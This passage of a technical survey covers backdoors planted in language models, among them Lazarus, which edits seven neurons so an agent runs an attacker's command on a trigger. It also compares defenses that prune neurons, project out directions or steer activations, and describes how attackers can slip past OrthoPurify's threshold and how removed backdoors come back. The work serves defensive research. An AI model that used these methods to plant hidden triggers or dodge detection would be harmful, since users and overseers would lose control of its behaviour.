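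Xiao, Huang and colleagues, in *CL-Guard* (2026), choose which neurons to keep instead of which to remove. Their method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the network's predictions on clean images, then selects a set of 60% of the neurons that preserves accuracy as well as possible. It switches off the others and trains the ones it kept. To recover lost accuracy, it then trains this sparse network alongside the full one. The two networks share the layers that produce features but have separate last layers, and each learns partly from the other's predictions. During this stage, the method adds weights to the sparse network, favouring large ones.

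Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, CL-Guard left an average ASR of 2.6%, compared with 8.0% for FT-SAM. Accuracy after CL-Guard was 92.5%, about the same as before the defense. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 2.1% for CL-Guard and 33.5% for FT-SAM, but CL-Guard reduced accuracy from about 57.2% to 52.5%, more than the four-point loss that Liu and colleagues allowed in 2018. CL-Guard also needed clean images equal to 10% of the training set, twice as many as in the tests of the other two methods.

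CL-Guard still assumes that backdoor neurons contribute little on clean images, an assumption close to fine-pruning's. Its training stage gives some protection if it keeps a few backdoor neurons. The eleven attacks tested did not include Grond, which would be a harder test because its backdoor runs through many neurons that the network also uses for clean images.

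## How far backdoors in language models are confined to a few neurons

Most of the measurements so far come from image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model writes text, so an attacker can make it do almost anything when the trigger appears, from printing one fixed command to answering requests it would normally refuse. In 2026, several groups studied where such backdoors are located and found that some occupy a handful of neurons, while others use parts of the model that are also necessary for processing ordinary text.

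### Neurons in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward part processes each token separately and adds its output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

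The neurons are in the feed-forward part. In most recent models, neuron $n$ has three lists of weights, $g_n$, $u_n$ and $d_n$. If $h$ is the vector that enters, the neuron's activity and the output of the whole feed-forward part are

$$a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h), \qquad \text{FF}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, d_n.$$

The function $\text{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth version of ReLU, close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. So $g_n$ and $u_n$ determine when the neuron is active, and $d_n$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. Pruning the neuron deletes one term from the sum and leaves the attention parts alone.

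### Seven neurons out of 12,000

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes Lazarus, the most confined backdoor in this group. An attacker with write access to a finished model edits a few dormant neurons in the last layer so that the model writes a chosen command when the trigger appears. The attack targets agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer. A single short command can give an attacker control of the machine, so the backdoor only has to produce a little text.

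In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. The model then predicted the whole command on at least 98.8% of test transcripts with the trigger and on none without it. That test made the task easier by giving the model the correct start of the command at each step, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still about 99% when the model wrote freely. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to control. With six edited neurons and a trigger in the text the agent reads while working, its ASR was 83.7%.

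The edits did little visible harm. Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks before editing and 37 after, a difference that could be due to chance because it attempted each task only once. Its accuracy on two sets of contest mathematics problems fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues don't report a pruning test. They say the edited neurons are natural candidates for pruning because the original model hardly used them, but that this doesn't show whether any given pruning rule would remove the command.

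Their other results do imply that an acceptable mask exists. The attack changes only the edited neurons, so cutting them removes everything the attacker added, along with whatever those neurons did before. When the researchers silenced 128 dormant neurons at once in the original models, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after was below 0.001 for both Nemotron and Qwen, so losing seven should matter even less.

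It is unclear whether a defender would find the seven edited neurons. Ranking neurons by activity on clean inputs looks promising, because the edited neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary text and came from the roughly 2% of the layer that had contributed least before the edit. However, their rank may change after the edit, and an attacker who expected this defense could choose more active neurons.

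The researchers also trained a detector to identify edited models from their weights, without the original model for comparison. It uses five measurements of the last layer, such as whether any neuron has unusually large or small weights and whether that neuron pushes strongly towards one token. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). If 1% of downloaded models had such an edit, a website that scanned 1,000 models at these rates would flag about nine of the ten edited models and 96 clean ones. The edited models were all variants of three base models, so the detector may do worse on other kinds of edit.

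*Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the research, emphasizes that advanced AI agents can identify the edits. Direct inspection gave more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones. In an exploratory test, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint, which is the mask a defender needs. But its instructions included an example location that happened to match one of the seven, and another session wrongly judged the clean model to have been altered.

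A backdoor this small leaves traces partly because so few neurons have to do all the work. If $N$ neurons produce the command, Zeng and colleagues prove that at least one of them satisfies

$$\|g_n\|\,\|u_n\|\,\|d_n\| \ge \frac{C}{N},$$

where $C$ depends on how much the neurons must add to the residual stream and on the vectors they receive. The bound falls as $N$ grows, much as each neuron's contribution falls when an attacker spreads a backdoor thinly. The researchers caution that a weaker bound doesn't prove that real edits would become harder to detect.

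The number of neurons also depends on the text the backdoor has to produce. Lazarus uses about one neuron per token of a fixed command. Different agent programs expect commands in different formats, and a single edit designed to work across many formats used 60 neurons. Its ASR on three programs was between 26% and 75%. On the program with the lowest ASR, most failures had the right command but a mistake in the surrounding format.

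### Damping the neurons behind a jailbreak

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, did test neuron removal, against a different kind of payload. In all four of their attacks, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They call their method DeCNIP, and it has three steps:

1. Search for substitute triggers. The defender looks for strings of three tokens that, placed before harmful requests, make the model's output resemble its output on harmless ones.
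2. Run the model with and without these strings, and mark the neurons whose average activity changes most.
3. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a small factor $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ would be ordinary pruning.

The first step relies on a shift the researchers saw in the middle layers of backdoored models. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the activity it produced there moved away from that of other harmful requests and towards that of harmless ones.

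For the second step, let $A_{\text{trig}}$ be a neuron's average activity on harmful requests with a substitute trigger, and $A_{\text{norm}}$ its average on harmful and harmless requests without one. When both are positive, the method marks the neuron if

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda.$$

In some parts of the network, it also marks neurons whose activity changes sign by more than $\eta$. This is close to ranking neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC), except that the defender uses a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one.

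The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the four attacks, in percent, with the attackers' original triggers. General pruning is a method for making language models smaller, and safety fine-tuning trains the model on examples of safe answers.

| Model | No defense | General pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 | 20.9 | 54.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 37.0 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
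| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 33.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 65.2 | 29.9 | 22.6 | 2.5 |

With the substitute triggers, the average after DeCNIP was 2.9%, although the paper's more detailed results imply slightly more than 3%. On a sixth model, Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP lowered the ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. General pruning did more damage, lowering Llama-2-7B's conversation score from 6.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while DeCNIP lowered it to 6.2. Safety fine-tuning did about as well as DeCNIP on Gemma and the two Qwen models but failed on both smaller Llama models.

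DeCNIP changed only about 0.1% of the neurons, which shows that changing this many can be enough. It doesn't show that the backdoors occupied 0.1% of the model, because Li, Han and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\lambda$ for each model partly to keep that share within a reasonable range.

It also suggests that the neurons weren't used only for the backdoor. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the ASR stayed low but performance on ordinary tasks collapsed. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 gave the best balance. The shared neuron in the earlier three-neuron network behaved the same way. A smaller or better-chosen set of neurons might still have been safe to delete. The paper gives the default $\alpha$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another, so it isn't clear how close the main experiments came to deleting the neurons.

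The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to know what kind of payload to look for. The search uses harmful requests and a classifier that recognizes harmful answers. There is no reason to expect it to find a Lazarus trigger, which makes the model write a command and has nothing to do with refusing requests. The experiments also relied on the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. The researchers kept a substitute string only if it succeeded at least 90% as often as the original trigger.

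Most of the strings the search found were gibberish that did not resemble the original triggers. One string worked on 57% of harmful requests in a Gemma model, while the original trigger worked on 37%. Some of these strings may be general jailbreaks that would also work on a clean model. Even so, damping the neurons that responded to the found strings disabled the original triggers, so the strings and triggers probably act through some of the same neurons. We would expect this if both work by switching off the model's ordinary ability to refuse.

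### Recognizing a trigger and acting on it

Neurons that respond to a trigger aren't necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German, with success rates of up to 99%.

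The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector $x$ inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, most of the $h_j$ are zero, and each direction $d_j$ is called a feature. To test a feature, the researchers set its $h_j$ to zero while the model generates text and check whether the output still switches language.

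They first looked for features that detect the trigger, being active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for a translation. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found nearly perfect detectors in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. But only those in the residual stream gave much control over the backdoor. Removing selected features there lowered the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and the share that continued in German from 92% to zero. One feature in the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, yet removing the selected features there made no difference.

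A defender who pruned the feed-forward parts by TAC could therefore remove excellent trigger detectors and leave the backdoor working. The model may carry the same information in other ways, or the detectors may not be on the path that leads to the switch.

Features near the output can also be misleading. In the residual stream after the last layer, the feature that best identified the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features there left the backdoor intact, with French output at 71% before removal and 77% after. Earlier layers have already determined that the output will be French, and such features largely reflect that result.

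A feature in the residual stream is a direction rather than a single neuron. The stream adds up the outputs of every earlier layer, so many neurons and attention components can contribute to one direction. Antoun and colleagues describe earlier work that traced the path of the French backdoor through the same 8-billion-parameter model. Attention components in early layers combine the words of the trigger, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the last feed-forward component turns it into French words. Pruning only neurons would leave the early attention stage in place. Disrupting the whole signal at the last word of the trigger can stop the backdoor, but it can also damage ordinary abilities.

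These experiments used the known trigger to locate the backdoor. The most effective autoencoders were also trained on text that contained the trigger unusually often. When the researchers removed the trigger from that text, the best valid results in layer 26 were much weaker, with French output falling from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. The main results also don't show how removing the features would affect the model's ordinary French or German.

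### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one trigger often affects its other backdoors too, which suggests that not every backdoor has its own separate neurons. They studied eight backdoors in six language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two switch the output to French or German, two make it positive or negative in tone, two make it all capitals or all lower case, and two make the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

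To remove a backdoor, the researchers briefly trained the model on texts in which ordinary text follows its trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Similar training without any triggers had no effect, so the backdoors weren't fading just because training continued.

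Fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently. They mostly survived when the other kinds were removed, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may use a broader or more robust mechanism than the other payloads. It could also use some parts of its own that training against the other triggers doesn't reach. The study removed backdoors only through training, so its results don't show how many neurons any of them needed.

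To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how similar the changes inside the model were. Let $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removing backdoor $b$ makes to the output of part $\ell$, where a part is an attention head or the feed-forward part of a layer. They measured these changes on texts that contain $b$'s trigger. For the removal of another backdoor $b'$, the distance is

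$$D(b', b) = \sum_\ell \left|\,\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

A small distance means removing $b'$ changed each part by about as much as removing $b$ directly would have. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

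The correlation doesn't show that similar changes cause the suppression. Once a trigger stops working, for whatever reason, the model processes texts containing it more like a model in which someone removed that backdoor directly. A small distance could therefore result from the suppression.

Part of the effect also has a simpler possible explanation. As Bouger and colleagues point out, all eight triggers consist of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore phrases of that kind. That can't explain the whole effect, because the fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and mostly survived.

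In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with more varied triggers. They put two to four backdoors at a time into Qwen3-8B agents. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, different languages and a formal style of writing, and the payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. Training a model to ignore one known trigger lowered the attack success rate of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Removing the internet-address backdoor weakened the others least.

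Their results also support the distinction between recognizing a trigger and acting on it. The researchers had trained the agents to write a particular phrase when they detected a trigger. After one version of the removal training taught the agents to refuse the harmful action, they still wrote the phrase every time but hardly ever carried out the action. The repaired image classifiers that relearned their backdoors from a few examples may also have kept the ability to recognize their triggers.

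### Why some backdoors are more local than others

Lazarus occupies seven neurons and the Gaperon backdoors involve much of the model, but they differ in more than how the attacker inserted them. DeCNIP's results allow a fairer comparison because all four attacks had the same payload, which was to make the model stop refusing. Two attacks edited the weights directly and two used training. Averaged over five models, DeCNIP damped 0.09% of neurons for the edited backdoors and 0.08% for the trained ones, leaving an ASR of 2.4% and 2.7% respectively with the original triggers. For this payload, the method of insertion made almost no difference to how well damping a few neurons worked.

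Editing a model's weights lets an attacker choose where the backdoor goes, while training puts it wherever the model learns it most easily. That often seems to be alongside abilities the model already has. For example, if a model already knows French, an attacker who wants French output only has to connect the trigger to that ability. The connection might be small, but a defender has to separate it from the processes the model normally uses to choose a language.

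Producing a fixed command relies less on the rest of the model, because a neuron in the last layer can directly raise the probability of each token without using much of what the model has learned about commands or computers. This probably explains much of why Lazarus needs so few neurons, and why its payload can be stored in neurons that the model doesn't need for ordinary text.

It is least clear whether a backdoor is confined to a few neurons when the model learned a fixed payload through training. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors are of this kind, and pruning their neurons one at a time would test whether a simple payload is enough to keep such a backdoor local. For payloads that reuse an ordinary skill, the Gaperon results suggest that defenders should look for directions in the residual stream, where a few features controlled behaviour that many parts of the model help to produce.

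## Removing directions or isolated modules instead of neurons

Pruning deletes single neurons or weights, so it can be unable to remove even a compact backdoor if the behaviour lies along one direction to which many neurons contribute, as the Gaperon backdoors do in the residual stream. A defender can instead try to delete the direction itself. If they control training, they can also try to confine the backdoor to one module and then switch that module off.

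### A direction that no mask can delete

Suppose a neuron reads two earlier neurons with weights $w = (3, 1)$, and the trigger raises both of their outputs by 1. The neuron's sum rises by 3 + 1 = 4. The trigger acts along the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, which has length 1. A defender can subtract the part of the weights that lies along $u$, an operation called projection:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot u)\,u = (3,1) - (2,2) = (1,-1).$$

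The trigger now changes the sum by 1 − 1 = 0. Pruning can't do this without deleting both weights.

| Weights | Change in the sum when both inputs rise by 1 | Change when the first rises by 1 and the second falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| First weight cut, (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Second weight cut, (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Both cut, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Projected, (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

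Cutting either weight leaves part of the trigger's effect and distorts the response to other inputs. Projection does not change the response to changes perpendicular to $u$.

The gap between pruning and projection is wider in real layers. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates and the unwanted direction has an equal entry in each. If a weight vector lies along that direction, pruning half its entries leaves half of the unwanted component. Projection removes all of it and doesn't affect the 4,095 perpendicular directions. A backdoor spread across many neurons may therefore still lie along a single direction.

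Projection removes useful signal when clean inputs use the same direction. If a clean input raises only the first neuron by 1, the sum now rises by 1 instead of 3. Shared directions can therefore make projection fail, much as shared neurons make pruning fail. The defender also has to find $u$, usually without the trigger.

### Directions that clean training doesn't use

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small adapter translates them for a language model, which writes the answer. Developers often fine-tune only the adapter. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for the backdoor in the difference between the fine-tuned adapter and the public original.

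Their method, OrthoPurify, needs the original weights and 64 clean examples, but no trigger and no trusted copy of the fine-tuned model. It treats each weight matrix as follows:

1. Subtract the original weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ from the suspect weights $W_{\text{bd}}$. The difference, $\Delta W_{\text{bd}}$, is everything that fine-tuning changed.
2. Fine-tune the original weights for eight steps on the clean examples and subtract again. This gives a rough picture of what harmless fine-tuning would change.
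3. For each of the two differences, find the ten perpendicular input directions to which it responds most strongly. Call these sets $V_{\text{bd}}$ and $V_{\text{pb}}$.
4. Measure the angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{10}$ between the two sets, using $V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}} = P\,\text{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \dots, \cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$. A small angle means that both kinds of fine-tuning use the direction. An angle near 90° means that only the suspect one does.
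5. Treat every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked by the backdoor, collect these directions in a matrix $D$, and compute $W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,D D^\top$.

The last step removes only what fine-tuning added. For an input $d$ along a hijacked direction, $W_{\text{pur}}\,d = W_{\text{bd}}\,d - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,d = W_{\text{pre}}\,d$, so the repaired adapter gives the same output for $d$ as the original.

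The 50° threshold comes from a comparison with adapters fine-tuned on clean data only. For all six attacks tested, most of the five leading directions were within 30° of the clean ones, and one was more than 70° away. Eight steps of clean training are enough because the main directions settle early. The hijacked directions found after two steps almost exactly matched those found with a fully trained clean model.

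The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, averaged over the six attacks. The payload was a fixed phrase in the model's answer.

| Model and task | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.0 | 82.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 | 32.0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 97.5 | 95.6 | 47.2 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 0 |
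| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0 | 16.9 | 51.9 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0 |

OrthoPurify reached 0% in each of the 24 combinations behind these averages. Clean fine-tuning, which used 1,000 examples, did best on Qwen3-VL's questions, but it lowered the average answer score there from 84.1 to 48.5, while OrthoPurify's average was 83.5. OrthoPurify's largest loss on questions was 8.8 points, for one attack on LLaVA.

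The comparison with pruning is less conclusive. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) were built for image classifiers. ANP didn't change the ASR of any attack on Qwen3-VL's captions, so it evidently pruned no neurons that mattered to those attacks, and a better mask may have existed.

The results were slightly worse in further tests. One backdoor in a different kind of adapter still had an ASR of 1.6%. For another, planted in the image encoder, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, while an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer 2.7% of the time.

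Yang and colleagues also checked whether the choice of directions mattered. When they removed the same number at random from the suspect model's ten, the average ASR was between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack, and single draws ranged from 0% to 100%. Removing the few hijacked directions is enough to disable the backdoor, but they can't produce it alone. An adapter that kept only those directions had a low ASR, so the backdoor also needs directions that it shares with the ordinary task.

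A large angle doesn't prove there is a backdoor either. The rule also marked directions in clean models, and removing them lowered one model's answer score from 71.0 to 66.9, although scores rose in the other three tests. The angle measures whether a short run on 64 examples uses a direction, so a legitimate skill that those examples don't exercise could be mistaken for part of a backdoor.

An attacker who knows the method can exploit the threshold. Yang and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty for straying from the directions that clean fine-tuning uses. At moderate penalties, the ASR after OrthoPurify was still between 91% and 96%. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to 0%, with an average caption score of 118.8, compared with 122.2 without the defense. Stronger penalties stopped the backdoor from forming. This is encouraging, but the test used one attack on one model,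 and a real defender can't tell whether the threshold is low enough. The best available rule is to keep lowering it as long as clean performance holds.

### When refusals lie along the same direction

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) measured how much projection can harm a language model. They assume the defender already knows the trigger, which makes the direction easy to estimate. In each layer, they subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on triggered ones, then adjust and rescale the result to get a direction $b$.

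Deleting the backdoor direction $b$ from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user reduced the attack success rate to 5.5%. However, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14.0 points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse requests.

Their method, NEEDLE, therefore protects four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$. It edits the matrices $W$ that write to the residual stream:

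$$u = b - R R^\top b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

The edited layer writes nothing along $b$, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. For example, suppose a component writes $(3,1)$, the backdoor lies along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ as before, and refusal is the first coordinate. The formula gives $(3,-3)$, which has no backdoor component and keeps the refusal coordinate at 3. Plain projection gives $(1,-1)$, which also has no backdoor component but reduces the refusal coordinate from 3 to 1.

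Preserving the protected directions requires a larger edit than plain projection. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $b$ and the protected directions, the edit is $1/\sin\varphi$ times as large, which is 1.4 times at 45° and 5.8 times at 10°. When $\varphi = 0$, no edit can remove $b$ and keep the protected directions.

NEEDLE also corrects errors that build up from layer to layer. On the insulting Gemma model, it left an ASR of 3.0% and raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 points. Protecting only the main refusal direction had left a rise of 11.6 points, so most of the overlap was outside that direction. Across six attacks, NEEDLE reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on a Qwen model of similar size.

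The worst result, 15.5%, was for a backdoor that makes the Qwen model refuse ordinary requests. Because its payload is a refusal, $b$ and the protected directions nearly coincide. Training the model to ignore the known trigger worked better on these backdoors, with an ASR of 0.5%. But after the same training, a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code still worked at least 84% of the time, whereas NEEDLE removed it completely.

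### Steering activations instead of editing weights

OrthoPurify and NEEDLE change the stored weights once. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and changes the activations each time the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector: $h \to h + \alpha v$.

Projection and steering can have different effects. Suppose the activation along the backdoor direction is 0 on ordinary text and 4 on triggered text. Projection makes both 0. Steering by subtracting 4 at run time lowers the activation to 0 on triggered text but to −4 on ordinary text, so they still differ by 4. Whether this stops the backdoor, and what else it disrupts, depends on how later layers respond. Steering is easy to undo, but the backdoor stays in the model file, so anyone who loads the model without the steering step gets the backdoor.

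*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to correct LoRA adapters, small add-ons that fine-tune a language model without changing its own weights. People share these adapters online. The defender assumes that the base model is trustworthy but the adapter may not be. In each layer, the defender computes a refusal direction with and without the adapter by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

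In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted the refusal direction much further than a clean one did. LoRA-Patch adds the vector $1.1\,r + 0.6\,o$ to the activations in the last eight layers, where $r$ is the base model's refusal direction and $o$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to $r$, both scaled to length 1. LoRA-Patch therefore mainly strengthens a direction the base model already had, whereas OrthoPurify deletes directions that look foreign.

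| Model | ASR before | ASR after LoRA-Patch | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% |

These are averages over five attacks. The three rival methods, including fine-tuning and a form of fine-pruning, never brought the average below 71%. Even with the best of the four methods, the backdoor still worked two times in five, so it was far from removed.

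All five attacks also had the same payload, which was to make the model answer harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that their adapters disturb the refusal direction or that strengthening refusal blocks some of the answers. Strengthening refusal might also block answers to harmful requests that contain no trigger. Like DeCNIP, it probably wouldn't stop a backdoor such as Lazarus, whose payload is unrelated to refusals.

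In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported a clearer failure in *Ghost Hunt*. They tried to disable the backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a direction taken from a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations. Anthropic had built the probe from six questions to catch backdoored models. Steering along its direction worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

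A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. The probe result fits the Gaperon result, where some features detected the trigger perfectly but did not control the output. It doesn't contradict the results for OrthoPurify, which uses the original weights for comparison, or NEEDLE, which uses the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

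Each neuron in a language model adds to the residual stream along one fixed vector, so every neuron has its own direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering with the vectors of selected neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. If a backdoor's direction happens to match one neuron's vector, pruning that neuron may have much the same effect as projecting out the direction.

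### Projected backdoors can return

Projected models can relearn their backdoors quickly, as pruned and fine-tuned ones did. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied LoRA adapters, which change a weight matrix by adding $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices. If $B$ has eight columns, everything the adapter adds to a layer's output is a combination of at most eight directions. Fu and Gao measured how the trigger changed the output of each adapted matrix and removed the strongest direction of change from $B$. This reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 0%, while using one shared direction for many matrices left it at 24.2%.

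The defender didn't need the trigger. Polite endings such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same directions, because $B$ stretches almost any change in its input towards its own strongest direction. But the method deletes roughly the strongest thing the adapter does in each place, which in a useful adapter might be the skill the user wanted. It should also fail when the adapter's strength is spread evenly over its eight directions, and Fu and Gao link the method's poor results on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, to such a spread.

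The repaired adapters were then trained on five poisoned examples. After one pass, adapters repaired with standard projections had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.7% to 100%, and those treated with NEEDLE or LoRA-Patch rebounded in the same way. A clean base model was still at 0% after one pass, so the repaired adapters must have kept something from the original backdoor. After two passes, the clean model also reached 100%, so the second pass is uninformative.

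The cause is visible in the gradient. If $z$ is the input to the adapted matrix, $g$ the gradient of the loss at its output and $\beta$ a scaling constant, then for one example

$$\nabla_B L = \beta\, g\,(A z)^\top.$$

Projecting $B$ doesn't change $A$, so $Az$ still carries the trigger's signal. A single training step can therefore start to rebuild the deleted direction. When Fu and Gao removed six directions and edited both matrices, the ASR was still 0% after one pass.

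OrthoPurify did better than pruning in a similar test. Yang and colleagues retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired with fine-pruning or CLP regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the backdoor returned much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The test didn't include a model that had never been poisoned, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor was left.

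### Giving the backdoor a module of its own

A defender who controls training can avoid the search for a direction by deciding in advance where the backdoor should go. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes a method of this kind from October 2026. Its developers add several specialized blocks to a language model and train it so that malicious behaviour goes to one of them. In outline, a layer with such blocks computes

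$$y = W_0 x + \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $W_0$ holds the original weights, $E_i$ is a block and $g_i$ controls how much it contributes. Before releasing the model, the developers set the suspect block's control value to zero.

They tested this on four model families, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task. In most tests the ASR fell from 100% to 10% or less, and ordinary answers changed little. *Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (2025) uses a similar design against noisy training data. One block absorbs the noise, and the model doesn't use that block when it answers.

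Switching off a block is a form of pruning, and the training makes an acceptable mask possible. Lockdown's separate masks for each client serve the same purpose in federated learning. Success depends on how cleanly the training separates the backdoor from the ordinary task, because switching off the block leaves any part of the backdoor learned outside it and removes any ordinary skill learned inside it.

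The approach suits a company that fine-tunes a model on data it can't fully check. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, because a supplier who planted a backdoor has no reason to put it in a block that the user can switch off.
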